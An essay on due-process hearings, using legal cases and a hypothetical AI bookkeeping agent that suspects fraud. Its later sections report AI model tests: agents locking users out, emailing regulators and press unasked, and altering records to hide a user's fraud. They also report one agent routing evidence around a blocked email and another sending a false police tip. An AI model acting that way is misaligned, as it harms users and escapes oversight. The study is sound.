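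White added that nobody can insist on a hearing just to ask the employer to be lenient and depart from what the law requires. The hearing helps the employer consider whether a step it is permitted to take is also appropriate. He thought an employee's only real chance to influence that choice was likely to come before the dismissal took effect, which is when Ridge's committee had failed to listen.

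### What the short hearing leaves out

The federal appeals judge Henry Friendly (1975), in *Some Kind of Hearing*, had listed what a fair hearing before an official body might include, and White cited the article in support of the employee's right to give reasons. Ballotpedia's *Procedural due process rights (administrative state)* gives the list in order and quotes the scholar Peter Strauss, who considers the list still "highly influential, as to both content and relative priority". Few of the listed elements are required before a dismissal.

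| Element on Friendly's list | Does *Loudermill* require it before dismissal? |
|---|---|
| An unbiased tribunal | No |
| Notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it | Yes |
| A chance to give reasons against the action | Yes |
| A right to present evidence and call witnesses | No, only to give one's own side |
| A right to know the opposing evidence | In part: the employer must explain it |
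| Cross-examination of opposing witnesses | No |
| A decision based only on the evidence presented | No |
| A chance to have a lawyer | No |
| A record of the evidence | No |
| Written findings and reasons | No |

Most of the missing elements make a hearing slow and expensive, and a later hearing can supply them. But impartiality, the first item on Friendly's list, need not slow a hearing, since someone with no part in the quarrel can read a reply as quickly as the accuser can. Verduin ruled on charges that arose from an accusation against himself. An AI agent has no reputation to defend in that way, but if it held the hearing itself, it would be judging its own suspicion.

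An agent could easily supply some of the other elements, since it can save the whole exchange and write down its reasons in seconds. The expense that justified omitting these elements for human employers is therefore a weak reason for an agent to omit them.

### Dismissal on suspicion in Germany

*Loudermill* covers public employers, so it does not apply to the owner of a small firm. German law also imposes the duty in private employment. It allows an employer to dismiss someone on a suspicion it cannot prove, but only under strict conditions, which Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) listed in *6 AZR 845/13* (2015). The suspicion must rest on concrete facts, be very probably true, and be serious enough to destroy the trust that the job depends on. The employer must also have done everything it reasonably could to clear the matter up, including giving the employee a chance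 to comment.

In a 1985 ruling reprinted by the German legal publisher Haufe, the court held that a dismissal on suspicion has no effect if the employer did not hear the employee first. But a dismissal for a proven act can be valid without a prior hearing, according to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mootcourt 2010 Lösungshinweise* (2010), a set of model answers for a student competition. Under a 2009 ruling, also in Haufe, if the employer skipped the hearing, the trial court must consider whether the evidence is strong enough to prove the act itself.

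The German rule differs from *Osborn* and *Polkey*, where a strong case did not excuse the failure to hear the person. It follows from the argument about accuracy. The court explained in 2015 that the hearing guards against hasty decisions and the danger of dismissing an innocent person. That danger is greatest when the employer is least sure. On either approach, the bookkeeping agent should ask, since it has only a suspicion and no court in which to prove anything more.

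The 2015 case concerned a 21-year-old bank trainee. In June 2011 he counted cash from the night safe alone, against the bank's rules, and a colleague later sealed the bundles. The central bank found ten fifty-euro notes missing. The trainee missed one meeting with his employer and avoided another by saying he was flying off on holiday, but he had actually taken a job in a foundry. On 21 July he met a board member and the head of training, who had not told him in advance what they wanted to discuss.

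According to the head of training, the bank raised the shortfall without giving the amount, and the trainee himself named the sum of 500 euros. The trainee said the bank had already told him that ten notes were missing. The courts believed the head of training and concluded that only the person who took the money would have known the amount. Before the trainee named the sum, his colleague had been equally suspect. The bank dismissed the trainee, and the Federal Labour Court upheld the dismissal.

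The trainee complained that the employer had not told him the subject of the hearing beforehand. The court accepted that advance notice helps people to prepare, take advice and decide whether to answer. But it can also give a guilty person time to hide evidence, and an innocent person's spontaneous reaction may clear them. So the employer generally need not announce the subject. If the conversation plainly overwhelms a trainee, or the trainee asks to consult someone they trust, the employer must stop and arrange another meeting.

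The bank only had to tell him that cash had gone missing at a particular branch on a particular day and ask whether he could explain it. It didn't have to show him its audit report. The American rule probably requires more, since an employer that has to explain its evidence would normally mention how much money was missing. If the bank had told him the amount, his knowing it would have proved nothing. Fuller notice makes it easier for an honest person to answer, but it can also make the answer less useful as a test.

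The case also shows that a hearing can go badly for the person it protects. If the hearing isn't recorded, the courts may also have to decide whose memory of the conversation to trust. An agent that asks its question by email would avoid that problem. A German employer, like the Travellers Club, may go ahead if the person won't answer. Under a 2002 ruling in Haufe, an employee who refuses to comment, and gives no relevant reason for refusing, can't complain that the employer didn't give more detail about its suspicions.

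### The international standard

In 1982, the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 158, a treaty on dismissal. Article 7 requires employers to give workers a chance to answer allegations about their conduct or performance before dismissing them on those grounds, unless the employer "cannot reasonably be expected to provide this opportunity". A companion recommendation adds that the worker should be able to have another person's help.

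Article 7 does not require a property interest, so a worker need not show any special claim to the job. Its exception depends on what the employer can reasonably do, and strong evidence against the worker does not trigger it by itself. An AI agent that can already email the person it suspects could rarely rely on such an exception. The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and many have not. UNHCR's *ILO Convention C158* lists Australia as a party, for example, but not Argentina or Austria.

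### The bookkeeping agent holds a short hearing

The American steps fit the bookkeeping example fairly well. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to withhold Friday's payment to the supplier it cannot trace.

The agent would first give notice of its suspicion and what it proposes to do: "I'm concerned that the monthly payments to this supplier may be for work the firm never received. Unless we can clear this up, I don't think I should prepare the payment due on Friday." The owner then knows what the problem is and how long there is to deal with it.

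Next, the agent would explain its evidence, including the weak points: "The amount is the same every month, and the invoices list only 'services'. I can't find a contract, a delivery note or any emails. The name isn't in the company register, and the address is a mail-forwarding office. One of the scans is poor, so I may have misread the name. You approved each payment, but I don't know what you were told about them."

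The agent would then ask about both the facts and the proposed step: "Who is the supplier, and what did we buy? A contract or an example of the work would help. Would holding back the payment cause a problem?"

The owner might send a folder of brochures and the name of the designer who made them. The agent would then have made the same kind of mistake as in Donnelly's case, where the facts in the file were right but their meaning was misunderstood. It should prepare the payment. Or the owner might never have heard of the supplier and have approved the invoices in a hurry. The payments would still look fraudulent, but the owner would now be the likely victim, and the agent should help stop them.

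The owner might also say that the money was their own pay, and that they had planned for the accountant to record it properly at the end of the year. The agent would have been right that the invoices were false, as the Cleveland Board was right about Loudermill's form. But if the accountant confirms the story and nobody has yet relied on the books, correcting the entries may be enough.

The hardest reply to handle is "Just pay it." The agent has learned nothing new, so it has to apply the standard of reasonable grounds to what it already knew. Those facts probably justify a limited step: "I still can't tell what these payments are for, so I've marked them as unexplained and I won't prepare this one. You can make the payment yourself. If your accountant looks into it and is satisfied, I'll correct the entry." They do not justify an email to the police, because an honest owner who is busy or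 annoyed might also refuse to explain.

The fuller hearing is the hardest step to copy. Ohio had a commission and courts that could reinstate a dismissed employee. The owner of a small firm has, at best, an outside accountant who can recheck the entry. That is probably enough for a payment held back over a weekend, since the owner can still pay it. But no accountant can undo a report to the police, so the short exchange would have to serve as both hearings, which the Court never designed it to do.

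## Which acts by an AI agent call for a hearing

The bookkeeping agent could do something milder than hold back a payment, such as ask a question, or something more serious, such as email the police. The question wouldn't require a hearing, since a question is how a hearing starts, but the email might. Courts have had to draw similar lines for officials. They look mainly at what the person stands to lose and whether somebody else still has to make a decision before the person loses it.

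### Taking something away and refusing to grant it

The usual English authority is the boxing case mentioned earlier, in which the British Boxing Board of Control refused McInnes a manager's licence without giving reasons. According to *Report files for Ainsworth v. Criminal Justice Commission*, the output of an academic computer program that generates arguments from precedents, McInnes had at various times held licences to promote, train and act as master of ceremonies. The Board revoked all of them and rejected his first five applications for a manager's licence. With his sixth, he asked for an oral hearing and advance notice of anything that might count against him. The Board refused, and he sued.

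In *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), the judge, Megarry, sorted decisions into three classes, in a passage that Alexi's *What is the duty of fairness for application cases?* quotes. In a forfeiture case, the decision takes away a right or position that somebody already has, as when a club expels a member. In an application case, it refuses something the person would like to have. Expectation cases fall between the two, because the applicant has some reason to expect a yes, as when a licence-holder seeks renewal. Forfeiture attracts the right to be heard, particularly when it deprives someone of their livelihood. McInnes was a mere applicant for the manager's licence, so the Board only had to decide honestly and without bias or caprice.

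Megarry's distinction has a basis beyond protecting what people already have. Someone who takes away a licence normally has a complaint against the holder, which the holder can answer, whereas a refused applicant may have done nothing wrong and may just not have enough in their favour. When a refusal suggests dishonesty, courts require more of the decision-maker. In a 1970 case about Crockford's, a London gambling club, the Court of Appeal held that the Gaming Board had to let applicants answer the information against them, although it could keep its sources secret.

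An early step also calls for less of a hearing than a final one. In *Wiseman v Borneman*, a 1969 tax case, a tribunal had to decide only whether there was enough of a case to proceed. The taxpayers wanted to see and answer what the tax authority had told the tribunal. The House of Lords said they could wait, because they would get a full hearing later. Lord Reid pointed out that nobody expects a prosecutor to ask for the suspect's comments before bringing a charge.

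But a preliminary step can itself cause harm. In *Rees v Crane* (1994), a commission in Trinidad and Tobago passed complaints about a judge to the President, who suspended him and appointed a tribunal to investigate. The Privy Council held that the commission should have told the judge about the complaints and heard his response before passing them on, even though the tribunal would later give him a full hearing.

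### Informants and the bodies that act on reports

A person who reports a neighbour to the police does not owe the neighbour a hearing. That duty falls on whoever acts on the report and could punish the neighbour or take something away from them. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive similarly separates reporting from investigating. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the directive as requiring effective reporting channels, adequate investigation of reports, and protection from retaliation for people who report.

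This arrangement makes sense for people. An informant can't impose a penalty, usually can't investigate, and may be afraid of the person they are reporting. The law can also punish knowingly false reports, which gives people a reason to be careful. These considerations apply poorly to an AI agent. It often has better access to the records than the police would, and nobody can physically hurt it for asking a question or fine it for lying.

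Some reports do so much harm by themselves that the law requires a hearing before anyone publishes them. In *Annetts v McCann*, an Australian case about an inquest into a boy's death, the coroner could make findings and recommendations but could not punish anyone. The High Court still required him to hear the boy's parents before criticising them or their son. In *Ainsworth* (1992), a Queensland commission had published a report recommending that the state keep a maker of gaming machines out of its gaming industry. The report was not binding, but it came from an official body and damaged the firm's reputation, so the High Court held that the commission should have heard the firm first. An informant therefore seems to be exempt from giving a hearing only if the report carries little weight until somebody has checked it.

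### From a question to an email to the police

The table applies these distinctions to the bookkeeping agent, starting with the mildest act. The last column shows what the legal analogy would require before the agent acts, though it may be sensible to do more.

| Act | What the agent resembles | Hearing beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the owner who the supplier is | An official making a preliminary inquiry | No |
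| Telling the owner that the invoices look false | An official giving notice | No, this begins one |
| Declining to prepare the next payment | A refuser | No |
| Stopping halfway through a job | A refuser, sometimes a decision-maker | Warning at least, and a hearing if stopping does real harm |
| Locking the owner out of the payment system | A decision-maker | Yes |
| Telling a co-owner or the accountant | An informant, if the recipient will check | No |
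| Writing to the bank, tax authority or police | An informant | No, if the report has only a person's weight |

Declining a task looks like an application case, because the refusal leaves the owner roughly where they were before they asked for help. The short exchange over Friday's payment in the last section went further than the law would require for a mere refusal. It was still worth having, because a refusal on suspicion of fraud calls the owner's honesty into question, as the Gaming Board's refusal did with its applicants' character.

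The comparison fails if the owner can't do the task without the agent. Suppose the firm set up its bank account so that only the agent can release payments. If the agent declines, no money moves, and the effect on the owner is close to that of a lockout. So the agent should know whether the owner has another way to do the task before it treats a refusal as harmless.

Stopping midway is harder on people than declining at the start. If the agent pays six of the firm's twelve employees and then quits because it noticed the strange supplier, the other six go unpaid. The owner had good reason to expect the agent to finish the job, much as in Megarry's expectation cases. The agent could finish paying the wages, which have nothing to do with the supplier, and raise its concern afterwards. If the suspicion concerns the job itself, the agent should say so and leave the work so that somebody else can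 take over.

An agent that reports inside an organisation is usually an informant. Suppose an employee is the user and the firm is the operator. If the agent tells the firm's manager about a suspicious expense claim, it is informing one principal about another. The manager can check the claim, and should hear the employee before disciplining anybody. But some firms could connect the agent's warning to a system that automatically suspends whoever the agent names. The agent is then the decision-maker, even though it only sent a message, because no person decides whether to suspend the employee.

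*Whistleblowing and the machine* proposes its own levels of reporting, starting with internal compliance, then an independent auditor, then a regulator. An urgent case can skip the first level. An institution screens each report to check that the allegation is coherent and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence. The bookkeeping agent's suspicion would probably pass this test because nothing in the ledger contradicts it, even though brochures in a folder the agent has never seen would clear the owner.

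Slavkovik and colleagues apply this scheme only to reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the system. They treat disclosing a user's secrets as a separate problem, an exception to confidentiality, partly to avoid "random snitching". Their examples, taken from earlier work on home devices, are a speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack and a smart house that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke from a teenager's room. They think it is unclear what the device should do in either case, and they favour a very high degree of privacy at home.

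### Why an automatic lockout is the clearest case

When an agent locks the owner out, it takes away access the owner already had. It decides and acts in one step, so no police officer, judge or manager reviews the decision before the harm happens. Without a hearing beforehand, the owner may have no obvious place to ask for one afterwards. If the owner talks to the agent through the locked system, the lockout may also cut off the usual way of responding.

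The harm can also reach people nobody suspects. Even if the supplier turns out to be a designer, the owner still can't pay the staff on Friday, and a one-line answer would have prevented this.

A report to the police may do more damage than a lockout because it is harder to undo. A lockout is still the clearest case for a hearing, since the agent alone decides it. An emergency might justify a brief freeze before any hearing, but that only affects when the hearing takes place.

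The bookkeeping agent has no authority over the owner, and holding a hearing would not give it any. By contrast, if a bank deploys an agent to freeze customers' accounts, the bank has both the authority to freeze them and the duty to make sure that customers get a hearing.

### What agents have done in tests

Lockouts and reports to the authorities have already occurred in simulations. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks) for its model Claude Opus 4. Testers had put the model in invented settings with serious wrongdoing by the user, and given it access to a command line and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model frequently took very bold action, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

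In one case reproduced in the system card, the model was managing information for a simulated pharmaceutical company, with instructions to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. While answering a simulated user's simple, loosely related question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events that had occurred in a drug trial. It emailed the US drug regulator and a government inspector general, copying the securities regulator's whistleblower office and the news organisation ProPublica. It did all of this in a single turn, before the user could intervene.

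The documents in the case were damning and included a date on which the company would destroy the data, which gave the agent a better reason to hurry than most agents will have. Still, it copied in the press right after reading the file, without first contacting anyone inside the company who might have had an explanation or wanted to stop the fraud. Anthropic thought such intervention might be right in principle but warned of a "risk of misfiring" when the agent has incomplete or misleading information.

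To compare models, Anthropic used other AI systems as auditors. People wrote 207 instructions for the auditors, who then invented scenarios and tools and posed as human users in conversations with the model. An automated classifier searched 414 of the conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4 (14%), 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These counts include actions other than lockouts and reports. The rates also depend on which scenarios the auditors were told to try, so they don't measure how often an agent in a real office would take such actions.

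In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a public tool for this kind of audit, and tried it on 14 models with 111 instructions. In one set of tests, models did a routine task in a fictional organisation, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the files contained deeply buried evidence of wrongdoing. The researchers removed one feature of the scenario at a time. Telling the model to act independently had the largest effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 0.25 for whistleblowing, on a scale from 0 to 1, when told to do so and under 0.05 when not. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the original scenario, about 0.8. Models also reported less when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing.

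Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may be following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. A hearing would help much less in these cases than in ones where the agent lacks a fact. An accused manager would reply that the water was clean, but the model already had that information and tried to report the company anyway.

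According to Anthropic, Petri has since become part of the assessment of every new Claude model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used the same tool and found that newer models still sometimes act against their principals. In one simulation, a founder called Marcus was closing his startup and using an AI agent on his laptop. The company's files showed a $35,000 "consulting fee" to his personal account, and his planned payout to investors left out this fee. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first helped him send the investors a misleading figure. After finding more evidence, it passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors while he was away.

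Marcus was guilty in this story, but an agent in that position is talking to the person it suspects, so it can ask about the fee before telling anyone. Lynch and colleagues argue that it should refuse to help any further, because it could be wrong about the user and a disclosure can't be undone. In the same scenario, agents far more often made the opposite mistake of helping with the fraud. GPT-5.5 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against Marcus in 13 of 20 runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. A rule that made agents slower to report would not fix this more common problem.

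In another scenario, an AI company was about to publish a safety result that an older test seemed to contradict. Thirteen models each went through the scenario 20 times. In 9 of the 260 runs, a model sent confidential information outside the company or tried to. Claude Opus 4.7 did this three times, six other models did it once each, and the remaining six never did. These figures leave out complaints made inside the company. The rates also don't predict how often models would do this in general, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

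In one case study from an earlier version of this scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its concern with the head of evaluations, then the team lead, then the company's leadership, who answered that they had seen the files and were confident in the result. The model accepted this. Then the head of evaluations resigned and the older results disappeared from the shared drive. The model tried to email outside auditors, and when the system blocked the email, it gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and drafted a post for her to publish. The exchange with leadership had done some good, since the model stood down after it. But the model stopped treating leadership's answer as final once later events made it look false, and a human whistleblower might have done the same.

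Models also blocked work openly. In a simulated research project that many of them seemed to find ethically troubling, Claude Opus 4.6 put the work on hold or changed it without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and told the team it had done so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same in 11. The team knew whom to challenge, but it was told only after the model had acted, so it did not get a hearing beforehand.

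### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An AI agent also sent a tip through a real police website in 2026, although it wasn't accusing anyone it worked for. On July 18, in a test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and performed example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page gave no description.

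The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Associated Press reporting in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they criticised the company for the delay. The tip named no suspect, so the model had nobody to hear. It was closer to careless form-filling than to whistleblowing, but it shows that a false statement can reach a police system even when no suspicion or wish to report a crime prompted it.

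### When an AI company acts against its user

AI companies also ban accounts and contact the police, and people sometimes describe this as the chatbot reporting its user. The company's role is different from the agent's. When the company closes an account, it decides for itself to take away something the user had. When it contacts the police, it is an informant, though it has the user's name and a full record of the conversation.

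*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on local reporting to describe a case in San Francisco. On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking. By early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

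In a second case, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and then that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a human team read them before the company contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*), and she now faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The sheriff said the woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. In a third case, Anthropic gave the FBI the data of a user in South Korea who had threatened the company's headquarters. The police visited him and found no dangerous materials (Radar Digital, 2026, *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*).

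None of these accounts describes Anthropic asking the user for an explanation before it acted. The man in San Francisco gave his to a reporter, and the woman in Florida gave hers to investigators. A company would understandably not want to warn somebody who may have a gun. Acting without asking is also roughly what the law expects of an informant, since the police can ask the questions. That justification is weaker when the company only bans the account, because the police are then not involved to hear the user's explanation.

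Staying silent can also be dangerous. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account over activity related to gun violence, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in and near Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Korean lawyer 정 (Jung, 2026) explains in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that OpenAI's internal standard for contacting the police was higher than its standard for banning an account, and says that the chats met only the standard for a ban. Victims' families and the provincial government have sued. Jung points out that a company may face negligence claims if it stays silent and privacy claims if it reports the user.

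OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for the figure, so nobody outside it can tell how many referrals were mistaken. Since July, OpenAI has also planned to tell parents when it bans a teenager's linked account over violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). For a teenager, the report to parents may have the most immediate consequences.

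### Whether an AI's report is like a person's

An informant can skip the hearing partly because the recipient will treat a report as one person's unproven word. The Philadelphia tip had even less weight because it was anonymous and vague, and a spam filter stopped it. The Florida referral led to an arrest, but it came from a known company, after people had reviewed it, with the messages as evidence. The two cases differ in almost every way, so they can't show how much a machine's involvement affects investigators' trust in an accusation.

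They do suggest that a report's weight depends on the name at the top and the evidence attached. An agent inside a firm could supply both. If the bookkeeping agent wrote to the tax authority from the accounts address, the email would seem to come from the firm, and an inspector might read it as a confession. The agent could also attach two years of invoices. A neighbour's phone call would have neither the firm's name nor its records behind it. The email would be closer to the official reports in *Annetts* and *Ainsworth*, which did damage before anyone had made a decision. If the agent sent a similar email to a bank, the bank's software might freeze the account as soon as it arrived.

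Scale is a separate concern. A human bookkeeper who misreads an invoice makes one mistake at one firm, but an AI agent that keeps the books of many firms may make the same mistake wherever a sole trader uses a name that is not in the company register.

Invented figures can illustrate how many honest people an agent might wrongly report. Suppose the agent works for 10,000 firms, each with one owner, and 100 of the owners are committing fraud. It correctly suspects 90 of those and wrongly suspects 2% of the 9,900 honest owners, which is 198 people. If it reports everyone it suspects, the police receive 288 reports, and fewer than a third are right. If it asks the owners first and nine in ten of the honest ones can clear the matter up, the wrong reports fall to about 20. As long as none of the guilty owners can persuade the agent that they are innocent, 90 of the 110 reports are then right,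 or about 82%.

Some guilty owners will persuade the agent not to report them. If half of them do, the police get 45 correct reports and 20 wrong ones. About 69% of the reports are then right, which is still much better than before, and about 180 honest owners avoid a visit from an inspector. But 45 frauds go unreported that the agent would otherwise have reported. How bad that tradeoff is depends on how well the agent can check an explanation and what a warned owner could do with the time.

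## Notice of the suspicion and a chance to reply

Asking people for their side before acting against them protects them only if they receive the question, it states the problem, they have time to answer, and their answer can still change the outcome. In the 2010s, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a computer system that sent people a questionnaire before ruling that they had committed fraud. Officials later reviewed more than 60,000 of these rulings and reversed about 70%.

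### What a notice has to say

Notice covers the suspicion, the evidence and the possible consequences. The hardest part is usually deciding how much of the evidence to give. The leading English case on this is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), in which the House of Lords ruled on the cases of four men serving life sentences for murder.

The Home Secretary had fixed the minimum period that each man had to serve for punishment and deterrence. As far as the prisoners could tell, the periods were 15 years, up to 20, 12 and 11. He had consulted the judges but would not tell the men what they had advised or why he had chosen those figures. The Home Secretary's lawyer argued that a prisoner already knew the circumstances of his own crime and could work out the reasons for himself.

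Lord Mustill, with whom the other judges agreed, rejected this. A prisoner knows what evidence the court heard, but not what the judge and the minister made of it or what else they considered. The prisoner couldn't safely guess, because in sample periods during the 1980s the Home Secretary had set a longer term than the trial judge advised in between 30% and 60% of cases. Lord Mustill said that people usually can't make a worthwhile case until they know what may count against them, so fairness will "very often" require the decision-maker to tell them "the gist of the case" they have to answer. Here the gist included the judges' reasons and the number of years they recommended, though the minister could withhold the documents themselves.

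An AI agent could easily reason as the Home Secretary's lawyer did and think "please explain these payments" is enough, because the owner in the bookkeeping example knows who the supplier is. But the owner doesn't know that the agent searched the company register or that it read a poor scan. Once told, the owner can point out that the designer never registered a company, or send a cleaner copy.

People also need to know what is at stake so they can decide how much effort to put into a reply. An owner who thinks the question is routine may send a three-word answer, but the same owner might look for the contract if told that the agent will otherwise hold back Friday's payment. Stating the consequence can alert a wrongdoer, but an honest person who doesn't know about it has no reason to hurry.

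### A score that nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly by a statistic that the software company SAS calculated. SAS compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the statewide average, then divided the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. A teacher at −2.01 and one at −1.99 got different ratings, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

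For several years these ratings made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Texas law gave teachers facing dismissal a generous hearing, where they could bring a representative, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. But SAS treated its formula and code as trade secrets and did not show them to the teachers or the district. The district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert, who had far more access than any teacher, could not reproduce them either.

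In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas applied a rule that a teacher must learn the cause of a dismissal in enough detail "to show any error that may exist". It relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. They could cross-examine the laboratory's director but couldn't have their urine samples retested, because the samples no longer existed. Unlike the controllers, the teachers also faced the problem that correcting one person's score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, at the district's expense, which could change everyone else's score.

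The ruling let this claim continue but was not a final judgment. It dismissed the teachers' other constitutional claims, including one that it was irrational to use the scores at all. The two sides settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge.

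An agent that tells the owner "this supplier has a fraud score of 0.94" has given the same kind of notice. Describing its own thinking may not help much, since a model's written reasoning may not be faithful to how it reached its conclusion, as Lynch and colleagues caution. But the agent can attach the invoices and say which register it searched and under what name. The owner can check these without knowing how the model works or relying on the separate rights to an explanation in data protection law. If the agent has only a score, it should look for evidence before it accuses anyone.

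### Background reports in hiring

Private employers in the United States already give a simple form of notice. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that intends to reject a job applicant or dismiss an employee even partly because of a background report it bought must first send the person a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. If the employer goes ahead, it must send a second notice that names the company behind the report and explains how to dispute it.

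This procedure doesn't require a hearing officer, and the employer doesn't have to draft an accusation, because the report shows what the problem is. An applicant named John Smith can see at once that a burglary conviction in the report belongs to a different John Smith.

The Act does less to protect the reply, because it doesn't say how long the employer must wait before acting. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission suggested in the 1990s that five business days would be reasonable. But the company that produced the report generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and the job may have gone to someone else by then.

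Courts also disagree about applicants whose reports are accurate. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Chicago recognized that such an applicant could benefit from a chance to put the record in context. In 2022 the federal appeals court in St. Louis held that the Act gives no right to explain an accurate report to the employer. On that view, someone like Loudermill, whose conviction was real, could see the report but couldn't insist on explaining it.

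### How Michigan's system found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later described how the system worked in an *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to make fraud findings, which they saw as "too punitive on the claimant". Michigan law defined fraud as an intentional misrepresentation or omission, so an honest mistake did not count as fraud.

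MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported. If an employer gave only a total for a quarter, the software divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine. The formula would show $400 of wages in every week, including the nine on benefits. The agency decided that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 a week from April 5 to June 28, 2014.

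When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire. People who had chosen to go paperless received it in their online account and got an email telling them to check the account. The email did not mention fraud or eligibility. Everyone else received the questionnaire by post at their last known address. The software could review claims from the previous six years, so many recipients had stopped dealing with the agency long before. The agency kept writing to addresses even after the post office had returned letters sent there.

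The questionnaire first asked whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits. It then asked, "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" and offered eight answers. Three of these led automatically to a finding of fraud, even if the person had denied giving false information:

- "I needed the money";
- somebody else had reported to the agency for them;
- somebody else had filed the claim for them.

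A victim of identity theft might well have picked the last option on the form. The form also invited people to add a statement and evidence, but MiDAS could not determine whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency.

People had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If they didn't, the system treated their silence as proof that they had knowingly deceived the agency. It made its decisions, usually at night, and then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and often different case numbers. In one, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid the person, and in the other it accused the person of deliberate deception without explaining why it thought the deception was deliberate.

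People had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system billed them for the money, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If they didn't pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

Michelle Davison's questionnaire went to an address in Flint where she probably no longer lived. A later letter to the same address came back undelivered. In December 2014 she phoned the agency and gave the address of a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and two weeks later it found that she had committed fraud. She said she learned of this only when the agency took her tax refund. She eventually won a late appeal.

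Some people who didn't reply could have been reached. Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire was in her online account for more than a year, during which someone opened the account 22 times. She admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. The agency charged her $7,095 for the overpayment and $28,380 as a penalty, then reversed the finding in 2017. Even if she was careless with her messages, that is little evidence that she had deceived the agency years earlier.

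### The reviews and the lawsuits

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, four months after a group of claimants sued. In November the US Department of Labor reported that the system had found deliberate fraud without any staff member assessing the person's intent, often because the person had not responded. It also criticized the agency for limiting the choice of answers and not clearly stating what it suspected.

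FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that Michigan's unemployment agency had overturned 93% of the first 22,427 cases it reviewed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency originally handled the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
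| Resolved by the computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the program, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages overstate how many people had done nothing wrong. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding based on a person's silence, so some reversals show only that the agency had never proved its case. The lower rate for cases that an investigator handled suggests that human involvement helped, though those cases may have differed in other ways.

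The same report gives some evidence of what a hearing can add. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them. The agency explained that at these hearings people often presented facts it had not seen.

The first lawsuit ended in February 2017 with an agreement to review past fraud findings. The agency's announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), also says that trained staff had reviewed all potential fraud cases since August 2015.

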